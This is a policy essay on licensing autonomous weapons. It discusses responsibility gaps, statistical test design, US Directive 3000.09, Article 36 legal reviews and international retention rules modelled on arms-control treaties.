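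Müller and Simpson had to answer the well-known objection that autonomous weapons create what philosophers call a responsibility gap. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed what would normally be a war crime. Suppose it deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender. The designers built it to act in ways they could not fully predict, and the commander never ordered this attack. Nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow held that a war can be just only if someone can answer for such deaths, so he concluded that it is wrong for armies to use these weapons.

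In reply, the memo compares autonomous weapons to medicines. A regulator tests a drug and licenses it with instructions. A doctor who follows the instructions is not responsible for a known side effect. The manufacturer is responsible for a defective batch, a bad design or a missing warning, and the regulator for the judgement that the drug does more good than harm. Similarly, the maker of an autonomous weapon would be responsible if it performed worse than the licence requires, and a commander would be responsible for using it in a town if the licence covers only open country. The licensing authority would be responsible for the error rate it accepted.

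Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, develop the same idea with a bridge. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. If it collapses under a seven-ton truck when the limit is five, the driver is to blame. But if a once-in-300-years flood destroys a properly built and used bridge, nobody is to blame, because making every bridge strong enough to survive such a flood would waste money that could do more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller use the term "tolerance level" for how reliable a system must be. They accept that a properly licensed weapon will sometimes kill civilians without anyone being to blame, and they think people already live with this kind of responsibility gap when they build bridges or take pills.

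They also deny that a weapon's intelligence excuses the people who deploy it. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa. He is responsible for the killings those children carried out, even if some of the children were almost old enough to be held responsible themselves.

This answers the question of whom to blame well, but the analogy with drugs is weaker on who accepts the risk. A patient takes a drug for their own benefit and can refuse it, whereas a farmer under a drone's flight path cannot refuse the risk, and the official who accepted it works for a foreign government that the farmer cannot vote out. Simpson and Müller note that a drug company may owe compensation for a side effect even when it did nothing wrong. A licence could impose the same duty on the state that uses the weapon.

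A licensing authority would need a count of every use of a weapon and every error, just as a medicines regulator needs to know how many people took a drug. If the regulator allows an antimalarial drug to cause hallucinations in 1 patient in 1,000, it cannot tell from a single hallucinating patient whether the drug meets that limit. Likewise, one burnt-out bus does not show that a weapon is worse than its licence allows.

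Müller expects autonomous weapons to make this easier, because they can record what they detected and what orders they received. That is plausible for a gun on a ship. But an attack drone destroys its memory along with itself. It also has no link for sending the record home, which is largely why an army lets it choose its own targets.

### Who protects foreign civilians

An army that replaces soldiers with machines protects its own people. Whether the machines also spare the other side's civilians makes little difference to the military result, since they destroy the enemy's tanks either way. The extreme case is a weapon instructed to shoot everything that moves, but the Blavatnik School of Government memo points out that milder settings also shift risk from soldiers to foreign civilians. Everyone has reason to want all armies to use weapons that distinguish civilians from combatants, but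 each army would bear the burden of its own restraint while foreigners received the benefit. Müller and Simpson therefore call such weapons an international public good, which no state has enough reason to supply alone.

A state has some selfish reason to test whether its weapons hit the right targets, because a drone that hits a tractor instead of a tank is wasted. That reason is weaker when drones are cheap, since wasting one costs little. *Beyond the Ban* (Loke, 2018) adds that unreliable weapons may harm the soldiers of the state that fields them. This matters less to a state whose troops are far from the fighting, and Loke warns that such a state may "test as you go". But a state still has a selfish reason to test for the risk of inadvertent escalation, because it would have to fight any unwanted war its weapon started.

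If the public-good argument is right, it also weakens the proposal. A government without enough reason to protect foreign civilians does not have enough reason to appoint strict inspectors on their behalf. Its licensing authority would judge applications from its own army, probably in secret and perhaps during a war. A state at war nearly always has urgent military needs, and *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) notes that Pentagon rules then allowed a senior official to waive the testing requirements, though not the legal review, to meet such a need.

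Later proposals have not removed this conflict of interest. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues favour a voluntary consortium of states that would write and revise standards, coordinate audits and verify compliance. Governments would still test their weapons with their own staff to avoid disclosing sensitive details. This makes it easier for states to join, but gives their rivals less reason to believe the results. In *A Brave Idea* (2023), Ghori and Yasin propose regulating development through a "social licence". The term normally means public acceptance of an activity, not a licence in the sense used here.

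### Better than which human?

Simpson and Müller define the better-than-human standard by comparing a foreign civilian's risk of being unjustly killed by an all-human army with the same civilian's risk from an army that also has autonomous weapons. The risk from the army with autonomous weapons must be lower, and as low as the technology allows. A weapon slightly better than a soldier would therefore fail if its maker could have made it much better.

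Sparrow thinks this is the wrong standard. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse this by saying that others typically kill three. The soldier should have killed no civilians. Sparrow argues that only someone concerned solely with the total number of deaths could accept a machine that is bound to break the rule sometimes.

Simpson and Müller reply that they care about more than the total number of deaths. They borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy halves the risk for everybody, leaving 20 deaths. Another almost removes it for 19 million people but multiplies it by five for the remaining million, leaving 11 deaths. Simpson and Müller reject autonomous weapons that would save more lives overall by sacrificing civilians in this way.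 Soldiers may gain more safety than civilians, but the civilians' risk must fall too. Anyone who objects to that inequality must tell civilians to stay in greater danger because soldiers would gain more.

That reply works if the attack would have happened anyway. But a weapon that errs half as often and flies three times as many missions endangers civilians more than the soldiers it replaced did. Testing can measure the weapon's error rate, but not how many missions a government will order. Simpson and Müller concede that autonomous weapons may make it too easy to go to war. They call this objection serious and don't claim to have answered it.

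Their argument also requires more than a good average safety record. A drone might be safer overall but still mistake a lorry common in one province for a rocket launcher. The drivers there would be like Lenman's unlucky million, so the authority would have to test the risk to them separately.

The result of the test also depends on which humans the authority compares the weapon with. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado was rushed and cut off from its headquarters. A rested drone pilot with ten minutes of video would probably do much better, so a machine might outperform the crew but not the pilot. The fairest comparison is with whatever the army would otherwise have used in that place, although applicants have a strong incentive to make that alternative sound worse than it is.

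### The number of trials

Suppose the authority requires that a drone attack wrong targets at a rate below 1 flight in 1,000. A thousand flawless trial flights would be weak evidence that a drone meets this standard. A drone with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 fails the standard, but it has a 0.999 chance of completing one flight without an error and a 0.999ⁿ chance of completing n flights. That chance is 37 per cent for 1,000 flights and falls to 5 per cent only at about 3,000. Requiring about 3,000 flawless flights therefore gives 95 per cent confidence, meaning that a drone with an error rate at or above the limit would pass no more than one time in twenty.

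*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) applies the same test to whether a driverless car is safer than a human driver. If the authority allows one error, it has to add the probability of exactly one error to the probability of none, and needs about 4,750 flights to keep the sum under 5 per cent.

| Errors allowed | Flights needed | Chance that a drone with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 passes |
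| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | about 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | about 4,750 | 31% |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 39% |

The last column shows that a drone with half the permitted error rate would fail the shortest test nearly four times in five. A manufacturer confident in its drone would therefore ask for a longer test that allows a few errors. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends that testers limit the risk of failing a good system as well as the risk of passing a bad one.

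The authority has to set the length of the test before the first flight. If it plans 3,000 flights and extends the test to 4,750 after a single error, a drone exactly at the limit gets two chances, and its probability of passing rises from 5 to nearly 8 per cent. Repeated applications increase the risk further. If a company submits twenty versions that are all exactly at the limit, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass by luck. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) also warns that results can look too good when developers have tuned a system to pass.

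All these figures hold only if the trials are a random sample of the conditions the weapon will meet in war. A drone might err on 1 flight in 10,000 over open country and 1 in 50 near villages. If only 1 per cent of the trials take place near villages, its average error rate in the trials is about 1 in 3,300, and it will probably pass the 4,750-flight test. If the army then flies half its missions near villages, the rate rises to about 1 in 100. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* notes that existing test cases often do not match the conditions in which people expect to use a system. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of targeting software that was trained on vehicles in forests and misidentifies vehicles in deserts. They add that repeated tuning at one test site can make a weapon perform worse elsewhere.

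The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand approaches to the same parked tank on the same sunny afternoon are closer to one trial than to 3,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines road tests of driverless cars without assuming independence, and finds that one more failure still significantly raises the number of tests required. Weapons, unlike driverless cars, also face an enemy. Soldiers will try different camouflage until something works, and an examiner cannot randomly sample tricks that nobody has invented yet.

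Even a weapon that meets the licensing standard will make mistakes. An army that launches 10,000 such drones in a year could expect up to ten wrong attacks. That may be better than the alternative in a large war, but one wrong attack on a tense border in peacetime could start a crisis. A limit of 1 in 100,000 would be more suitable there, and showing that a drone meets it would take about 300,000 trials without an error.

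### From application to withdrawal

Suppose a company has built a drone to hunt self-propelled guns, which are artillery pieces on tracked vehicles. It applies to its national licensing authority and submits the design, the exact version of the software and a list of proposed uses. It gives enemy jamming as its compelling reason for autonomy. The authority asks the artillery officers who would launch the drone what they need and how they would use it. Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues (2020) include such early contact with users in a possible certification process for military AI, in *Modernizing Arms Control*, a study for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. They wrote mainly about software that advises commanders, but most of their process suits weapons too.

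The authority sets a test of 4,750 flights and allows one error. Most flights are simulated, and the rest take place over a range with real vehicles, including farm machinery. Persi Paoli and colleagues also call for adversarial testing, so a separate team tries to deceive the drone with decoys and paint. Müller and Simpson's standard would require no further tests, because it concerns only the laws of war. But Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon on a border that mistakes warning shots for an attack and fires back. An authority that wanted to prevent such mistakes would add trials in which a foreign patrol does something alarming and the right response is to do nothing.

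The drone mistakes one combine harvester for a gun and passes. The authority attaches four conditions to the licence:

- **Target type.** The drone may attack self-propelled guns, but not lorries or people on foot.
- **Area.** It may search only farmland that the commander has marked on a map, at least two kilometres from any inhabited village or neutral border.
- **Duration.** It must stop searching after forty minutes, because the commander's knowledge of who is in the area goes out of date.
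- **Number of attacks.** Each drone may attack once, and a unit may launch no more than ten before someone examines the results. All the drones run the same software, so a situation that fools one will probably fool the rest.

Officers up the chain of command have to complete training on what the drone cannot do, which Persi Paoli and colleagues consider essential.

The first approval is provisional and covers 200 drones for six months. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains why aircraft regulators can reason this way. An airliner may complete about 1,000 test flights before certification, while all the aircraft of its type may eventually make 100 million flights or more, so no regulator can demand proof for the whole period. Regulators need confidence only in a small fleet for the first six months, which then provide evidence for a larger fleet. This method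 depends on hearing about failures, and a drone's mistaken attack behind enemy lines can go unnoticed in a way that an airliner crash cannot.

After four months the enemy starts to hide its guns under netting, and the company retrains the software to recognise them. The new version may also attack hay bales under a tarpaulin. The 4,750 flights tested the old version, which the army no longer wants to use. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a method for using earlier confidence in a driverless car to reduce the testing it needs. The authority might accept a shorter test on similar grounds, but only if the old evidence could be shown to still apply. Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that American policy requires a new review after a "substantial" update without defining the word. If the company updated the software monthly and the authority repeated the full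 test each time, the tests would require 57,000 flights a year. Nearly all would have to be simulated, and a simulation contains only the enemy behaviour its programmers thought of.

A year later, the army has reported 2,000 flights and six wrong attacks. A drone exactly at the limit would average two wrong attacks in that many flights, and the chance of six or more would be less than 2 per cent, so the authority suspends the licence.

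Enforcing the suspension is harder. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest recalls like those in the car industry, which would block a faulty system until its maker repaired it, and built-in switches to deactivate it. They acknowledge that a recall depends on continuous monitoring, which may be difficult in a military setting, and that commanders would have to accept the restrictions. A commander might reasonably worry that an enemy could find the switch. Under Müller and Simpson's scheme, an officer who kept launching the drone would risk prosecution for a war crime, but the prosecutor would need support from a government that was still fighting.

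### Proportionality has no answer sheet

An examiner can mark a test of distinction because they know which vehicles on the range are guns, but a test of proportionality has no agreed answers. Sparrow lists what an attacker must weigh before endangering civilians, including how much the target matters, whether another weapon would do, and whether the chance to attack will come again. He thought in 2016 that only a machine with human-level general intelligence could make such judgements. AI has since become much better at reasoning about context, which weakens that part of his argument. But an examiner still cannot score the weapon, because experienced officers disagree about how many civilian deaths a given target could justify. In *Trust or Bust*, a review of 45 articles, Cools and Maathuis (2024) also found no practical method for imitating this qualitative judgement.

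Müller replies that the weapon need not make this judgement if its commander does. The officer in charge of a Phalanx gun lets it fire freely only when fast objects near the ship are almost certainly hostile missiles. Similarly, a commander could release an armed drone over a stretch of sea that is likely to contain only enemy warships. Sparrow largely accepts this argument for such settings, and also for air combat and attacks on air defences. The imagined licence's conditions on area and duration would likewise limit the weapon to settings where a commander can make this judgement in advance.

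This is probably the best available solution, but it gives up part of the original proposal, which was to include technical standards for proportionality as well as distinction. It also depends on the commander being right about who is there. Surrender and injury remain a problem even on a battlefield without civilians, because the law forbids attacks on people who can no longer fight. A sinking ship whose whole crew is at the pumps may look the same on radar as one preparing to shoot. The examiner does know the correct answer in these cases, so the trials could include disabled and surrendering vehicles. Weapons that attacked them would fail, and these might include many that are otherwise accurate.

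### Killing people at any error rate

ICRAC (2018), the committee for robot arms control to which Altmann and Sauer belong, maintains that no autonomous weapon should ever be allowed to engage human targets. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that thousands of scientists and AI experts, more than 24 Nobel Peace laureates and more than 160 religious leaders and organisations have demanded a ban.

Sparrow bases the philosophical case on Thomas Nagel's view that people owe one another a minimal respect even in war. A soldier who decides that the man in front of him is a combatant has at least considered whether that man has a right not to be shot. If a machine selects the man, nobody has considered him, and better sensors would not change that. Sparrow also sees a weakness in this argument, which in its strongest form treats the machine as the killer. If the machine is only a tool, the officer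 who launched it did the killing, and whether the method is disrespectful depends largely on convention. He thinks this is still enough to justify a prohibition.

Simpson and Müller draw the opposite conclusion, because conventions change. Artillery kills large numbers of people whom the gunners never see, and hardly anyone now considers it dishonourable. They compare the horror of being hunted by a robot with shoppers' early dislike of self-checkout machines, and expect the horror to fade as robots become familiar. They may be right, but people have grown used to bad things before, so its fading would not show that the horror is mistaken. Simpson and Müller say only that every objection they can find to such a change assumes its own conclusion.

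A licensing authority cannot settle this dispute with more trials. It could refuse every application for a weapon that targets people and consider only those for weapons that target objects. Loke recommends a similar combination: a treaty that bans a narrowly defined class of weapons, and other rules to guide the development of the rest. But the imagined drone attacks guns with crews inside them, and under Nagel's principle it seems not to matter whether the software recognises the gun or the men. An authority that fully accepted the objection could license autonomous weapons only against targets with nobody aboard, such as the missiles that a Phalanx shoots down.

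## National approval systems already in force

No government has set up a licensing authority like the one Müller and Simpson proposed. The closest thing in force is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Many other states have only the legal review that Article 36 requires, and some of them do not conduct it.

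### Which weapons need senior approval

The US Department of Defense first issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The new version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator is watching and can stop. Like the Chair of the Group of Governmental Experts in 2026, the directive treats a particular formation of tanks as a target that an officer can select, but not a whole model of tank.

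An autonomous or partly autonomous weapon needs senior approval unless it falls under one of four exemptions:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that protect a staffed base or a crewed ship or vehicle from sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at equipment
- supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles, and that also fire only at equipment
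- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers

The directive does not apply at all to cyber weapons, mines or unarmed drones.

The second exemption covers the Phalanx gun and probably also a Patriot battery that fires automatically to protect a base. A crewed aircraft seems to count as equipment, even though shooting it down kills people. So a new version of the Patriot, which destroyed a British Tornado in 2003, might enter service without senior approval, although the army would still have to test it and lawyers would have to review it.

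The first exemption depends on what the military intends. It covers homing missiles that find their target after launch, as long as crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target is in view when the missile starts searching. The weapon then counts as semi-autonomous because of the crew's procedures, not its software. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, observes that the American military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous because of doctrine alone, although they could act autonomously. Paragraph 25 of the Group's report would probably class such weapons as autonomous, because its definition depends on what a weapon can do. The Group's definition is also more useful to a foreign officer who has to guess what the weapon might do, since nobody can see from outside which procedures a crew is following.

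### Two approvals

The imagined drone that hunts self-propelled guns would need approval because it selects its own targets and is not defending anything. Before formal development, which begins after the preliminary design, three officials would have to agree to it: the under secretary of defence for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Before fielding, it would need a second unanimous approval, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. The under secretary for policy handles defence relations with other countries, so at least one of the three has a professional reason to consider how a rival might react to the weapon.

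At the first stage, the officials examine a design and a set of plans. Commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The design must take account of risks to people and objects that are not targets, and must resist tampering. The drone must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or request instructions from an operator. If the enemy has jammed its link, it can only break off. The officials also want a preliminary legal review and a plan for realistic tests.

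For approval at the second stage, tests must have assessed the drone under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to deceive it, and shown that engineers can quickly reprogram it if it behaves in unintended ways. Its crews need suitable training and controls they understand. The military must have a way to notice changes in the drone's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail. Lawyers must also have finished their review.

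Much of the directive matches what Müller and Simpson propose, but it sets no maximum error rate. It requires the military to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" and makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it doesn't publish any. It also does not require the drone to be better than a human, or the army to have a compelling reason for automating the attack. One advantage of not fixing a number is that officials could demand the lower error rate that a tense border calls for, since testing has to be "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement", though the directive does not require them to take crises into account in this way.

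The phrase about human judgement is also broader than it may seem. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that it does not require manual control of the weapon, and that people can exercise judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use it. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told the news site NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). This describes the directive poorly, because it sets out how to approve weapons that attack without further human intervention.

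### Waivers, updates and withdrawal

Any of the four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The weapon must still undergo testing and legal review. The directive sets no time limit on the waiver. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of every waiver.

A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved version. Retraining the imagined drone to find guns under netting would probably require new approvals, because both the algorithm and the expected countermeasures would have changed. Smaller changes require only tests, with simulation where feasible, to show that the safety features still work. But the service that wants the drone decides whether to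 submit it, and may choose to ask a working group of Pentagon officials for advice.

American approval therefore resembles a licence in that the military must obtain it in advance, officials can refuse it, and it covers only certain missions, targets and surroundings. Commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon for a task outside its exemption.

The resemblance is weakest when something goes wrong. The directive has no procedure for suspending an approval. The Pentagon can order units to stop using a drone, as it can with any weapon, but it doesn't have to do so when errors pass a limit. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which American forces depend. A manufacturer therefore could not hold the kind of deactivation switch that Persi Paoli and colleagues suggested for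 recalls, although a government office could.

### The revision ordered in 2026

The Pentagon does not appear to have changed the directive in 2025, since in March 2026 the Congressional Research Service still gave January 2023 as the latest update. The presidential memorandum, which Donald Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ordered a new version within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the yearly review puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The update was still pending when Tan wrote in late July, and no new version seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest one known. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days, so members could learn of a revision before the public does.

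The memorandum says that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy". Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, feared that a hasty revision would weaken the safeguards. In a letter to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned of friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident so that the host country would restrict or expel American forces. This is another way a state could misread an attack, because the host would blame the United States for one that a third state had engineered.

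Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he was less concerned because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. But there is pressure to approve weapons faster. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo from that autumn meant to reform the Pentagon's slow approval of weapons that shoot down drones. Many of these weapons would qualify for an exemption from the senior review anyway.

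A directive is departmental policy, so the department can rewrite it. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would write the review process into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft would also require weapons to record how they selected targets, and would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. An official who wanted to suspend an approval would need such records. The draft assigns performance checks to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon.

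### What is known about the results

Human Rights Watch (2023) found that as of 2019, seven years after the first directive, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. The services may not have wanted any weapon that needed it, or they may have avoided proposing one because the process was so unclear. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) gave some support to the second explanation. They thought the new version of the directive, with its flowchart and working group, had turned a vague process into one officials could follow, and had added no major new restrictions.

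Little is known about later reviews either. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Congress has required an annual report on approvals and deployments until the end of 2029, so some legislators should know more. But the public has no count of applications, approvals and refusals, so it cannot tell whether the three officials are strict.

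*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers an October 2026 report by the congressional watchdog, which surveyed projects that included weapons for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage. Officials acknowledged that their projects did not always keep closely to the department's AI guidelines. This matters because the directive requires weapons to follow the Pentagon's AI principles, but it does not show that any weapon skipped a required senior review.

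### How a legal review works

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges the more than 170 states that have joined it to review the legality of new weapons. The usual estimate is that only about twenty do so systematically, but the true number may be higher because a state need not publish its procedure or its findings. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews the legality of its weapons as a matter of policy.

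A government lawyer normally first checks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as treaties do for chemical weapons and blinding lasers. The lawyer then considers whether it would cause unnecessary suffering or is by nature indiscriminate. The review of an ordinary rifle can largely end there, because the soldier who fires it has to choose lawful targets. An autonomous weapon does part of that soldier's work, so the lawyer also has to ask whether troops could use it as planned and still meet the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Engineers supply test results, and officers explain how they plan to use the weapon. The lawyer may approve it, reject it, or recommend restrictions, such as using it only at sea.

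An autonomous weapon is harder to review because it has fewer fixed properties to examine. A bullet that expands in a test block will expand in a body anywhere in the world, but a drone's accuracy varies from place to place. Reading the drone's code would not show where it will fail, because that depends on what was in its training images. A lawyer who asks for those images, and for tests in the places where the army expects to fight, can find many such faults and restrict the drone to conditions in which it did well. But the lawyer cannot foresee every street the drone will fly over, or decide whether an attack that no commander has yet planned would be proportionate.

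Article 36 applies to "new" weapons but does not specify how much a weapon must change before it counts as new. A lighter battery probably makes no legal difference, while an update that lets a drone attack people as well as vehicles clearly requires another review. Monthly retraining on new images from the front is harder to classify, because each update may be minor but the drone may be very different after a year. A drone that kept learning in service might no longer match the version lawyers approved after less than a week. An army can freeze the software between reviews, but then the drone does not keep up with changes in the enemy's camouflage.

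The American directive requires a legal review whenever a service intends to modify an autonomous weapon, but a new senior approval only if the modified weapon would differ substantially from the one already approved.

### Britain and China

Britain is a party to the Protocol, and its Ministry of Defence lawyers carry out the reviews. The ministry's rulebook for military AI, Joint Service Publication 936, dates from November 2024. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the rulebook's standard is "appropriate human oversight", while the ministry's wider policy refers to "meaningful human control" through human involvement suited to the context. Under that policy, an officer may exercise control by watching the weapon or by setting limits on it beforehand. The British and American standards both rely on the word "appropriate", which lets officials adapt the standard to each weapon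 but gives outsiders little to check a decision against. Britain has no public counterpart to the American requirement that three named officials approve a weapon twice.

China is also a party to the Protocol, so it has the same duty to review new weapons, but it is not known to have published who conducts its reviews or by what procedure. In a 2022 paper for the CCW, it listed the features of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon, one of which is that nobody can stop it once it has started. The list may describe what China would accept in a treaty, but other governments cannot learn from it how a Chinese official decides whether a particular drone may enter service.

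| | United States | Britain | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independence of the decider | Low: senior Pentagon officials | Low: defence ministry | Unknown |
| Published standard | Detailed, with no error rate | General principles | No approval standard known |
| Conditions attached | Approval limited to certain missions, targets and surroundings | Legal reviewers can recommend limits on use | Unknown |
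| Power to withdraw | No set procedure, but the Pentagon can order a halt | No set procedure known, but the ministry can order a halt | Unknown |
| Other states learn the result | Not routinely | Not routinely | Not routinely |

### Whether a military can license itself

Militaries argue that they should approve their own weapons because only they know how their troops will use a weapon and which enemy tricks it has to withstand. They also argue that disclosed test results would show an enemy which camouflage defeats the weapon. A military also has good reason to be careful, since an unreliable weapon may kill its own soldiers. Horowitz trusts the Pentagon because of this incentive, and Gallego's letter cites protecting American troops as a main reason for rigorous tests.

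Critics reply that a body cannot license itself. Every official who decides on applications under Directive 3000.09 works for the department that wants the weapon, which can also waive or rewrite the rules. A conscientious official might still refuse an application, but would have to go against colleagues and perhaps the secretary. Human Rights Watch argues that transparency is needed to build trust and let others monitor whether the policy works. The military's self-interest is also less reassuring for foreign civilians than for American soldiers, for the reasons Müller and Simpson gave when they called discriminating weapons a public good.

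The critics are right about independence, and secrecy is a weaker reason to keep approval inside the defence ministry than it appears. A national authority outside the ministry could employ engineers with security clearances and examine the results in private. Congress already receives reports on approvals and waivers, so a government can share at least some of this information beyond its military. The need for expertise is a better reason, because an outside authority would have to recruit people who understand current combat, and most of them work for the armed forces or their suppliers.

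Suppliers cannot easily fill the gap by setting their own conditions. Liang recounts that in early 2026 the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic after it refused to give up contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

Secrecy is a much stronger argument against telling other states. Even a very strict independent authority would not by itself reassure a rival that never learned what the authority had tested or refused. Allies may not know much more than rivals. Gallego asked Hegseth whether allied governments had been briefed on American autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory, and how often. Gallego had received no answer when NOTUS spoke to him the following week.

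## Licences to keep and transfer, and an international authority

The American and British approval systems cover weapons that an army wants to develop or put into service. Neighbouring states may worry just as much about stored weapons and who will buy them next. In 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts came close to a common rule on keeping and transferring autonomous weapons, but dropped it in its last week.

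### The retention clause

Under the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS, states were to "refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The one exception allowed a state to keep, acquire or transfer such weapons "solely for the purposes of training and the development of countermeasures". The state had to keep to the minimum quantity necessary and destroy the weapons once it no longer needed them.

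An army might capture forty enemy drones that dive at any warm vehicle, whether it is a tank or an ambulance. It would not be allowed to use them in combat, because they cannot tell the two apart, but its engineers might want to test their own jammers and decoys against them. Under the exception, the army could keep as many drones as the engineers needed, perhaps a dozen, until the tests were finished.

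This is a sensible aim, since it is hard to build a defence against a weapon one has never tested. The disarmament campaigner Ray Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that the Chair told an online consultation in January that the paragraph came from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. That treaty lets its parties keep a few cluster munitions to develop countermeasures and to train people in finding, clearing and destroying them. The draft's looser wording mentioned only "training", which an army could take to include training its own crews to attack with the weapon.

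The cluster munitions treaty also requires a state that keeps any munitions to report every year how many it has, of what type, and what it has used them for. The best objection to the paragraph came from a participant in the consultation, who complained that the draft had left such duties out. Without reports, a government that learns that a neighbouring state has a hangar full of prohibited drones cannot tell whether they are kept for testing or for war. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines has a similar exception, and some of its parties have kept thousands of mines for years while using few or none of them. Other states know this only because the treaty requires yearly reports.

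Other participants objected that the draft would make it acceptable to keep weapons that humanitarian law already prohibits. This objection seems less convincing, because humanitarian law mainly forbids the use of such weapons and leaves possession to specific treaties. A limit on possession, even one with a loophole, would have been new for autonomous weapons.

The paragraph would have applied to few weapons. Each state would have decided through its own legal review which of its weapons could never be used lawfully. Hardly any weapon fits that description, since even a very crude one might be lawful against warships on an otherwise empty sea. A government that wanted to keep a drone would have had little trouble finding a lawful use for it, so the rule would mostly have covered captured weapons and designs that a state had already given up on.

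On 3 September 2026, a day before the Group adopted its report, the Chair removed the paragraph, which by then was number 34 and had gone through many versions. Some delegations would not accept the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, the Chair explained in the transcript published as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The weaker "should" risked diluting obligations that states already had. The Chair suggested that future negotiations might return to the matter. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. Armenia, which lost a war in 2020 to an Azerbaijani army equipped with Turkish and Israeli drones, would also have liked the text to address transfers and diversion, in which a weapon ends up with someone other than the approved buyer.

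Delegates do not appear to have restored the paragraph. The following week Austria was still complaining of "important paragraphs deleted", according to the United Nations transcript of preparations for the Review Conference. Human Rights Watch notes that the adopted report also lost its references to design and development. The remaining text is mostly about how states use autonomous weapons, so it offers little basis for a licence to keep one.

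### One tonne of nerve agent

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 and with 193 parties, has a fuller retention rule. Its strictest controls cover its Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin, VX and mustard gas, which have killed people in war and have almost no peaceful use. Armies still need small amounts to test gas masks and detectors, and a few of the chemicals have medical uses.

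The Chemical Weapons Convention permits Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes only. *Managing RAS*, a 2020 paper by Klijn and Okano-Heijmans for a Dutch army project, describes the same approach under the name "white-listing", in which a rule states what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. The paper mentions it as an option for autonomous weapons, partly because supporters of a ban had not agreed on what to ban.

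Each state may hold at most one tonne of these chemicals in total, and may acquire at most one tonne a year. A tonne of sarin could kill a great many people in a crowded city, but it would not sustain a military campaign. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons when it joined, and the United States about 28,000.

A state may make these chemicals at one small facility that its government has approved. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and all but the smallest vessels may hold no more than 500 litres in total. A state that wanted to produce tonnes would therefore have to rebuild the plant. The government may also approve a second site for protective work, limited to 10 kilograms a year, and laboratories for research and medicine, each with the same limit. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine doesn't need this approval.

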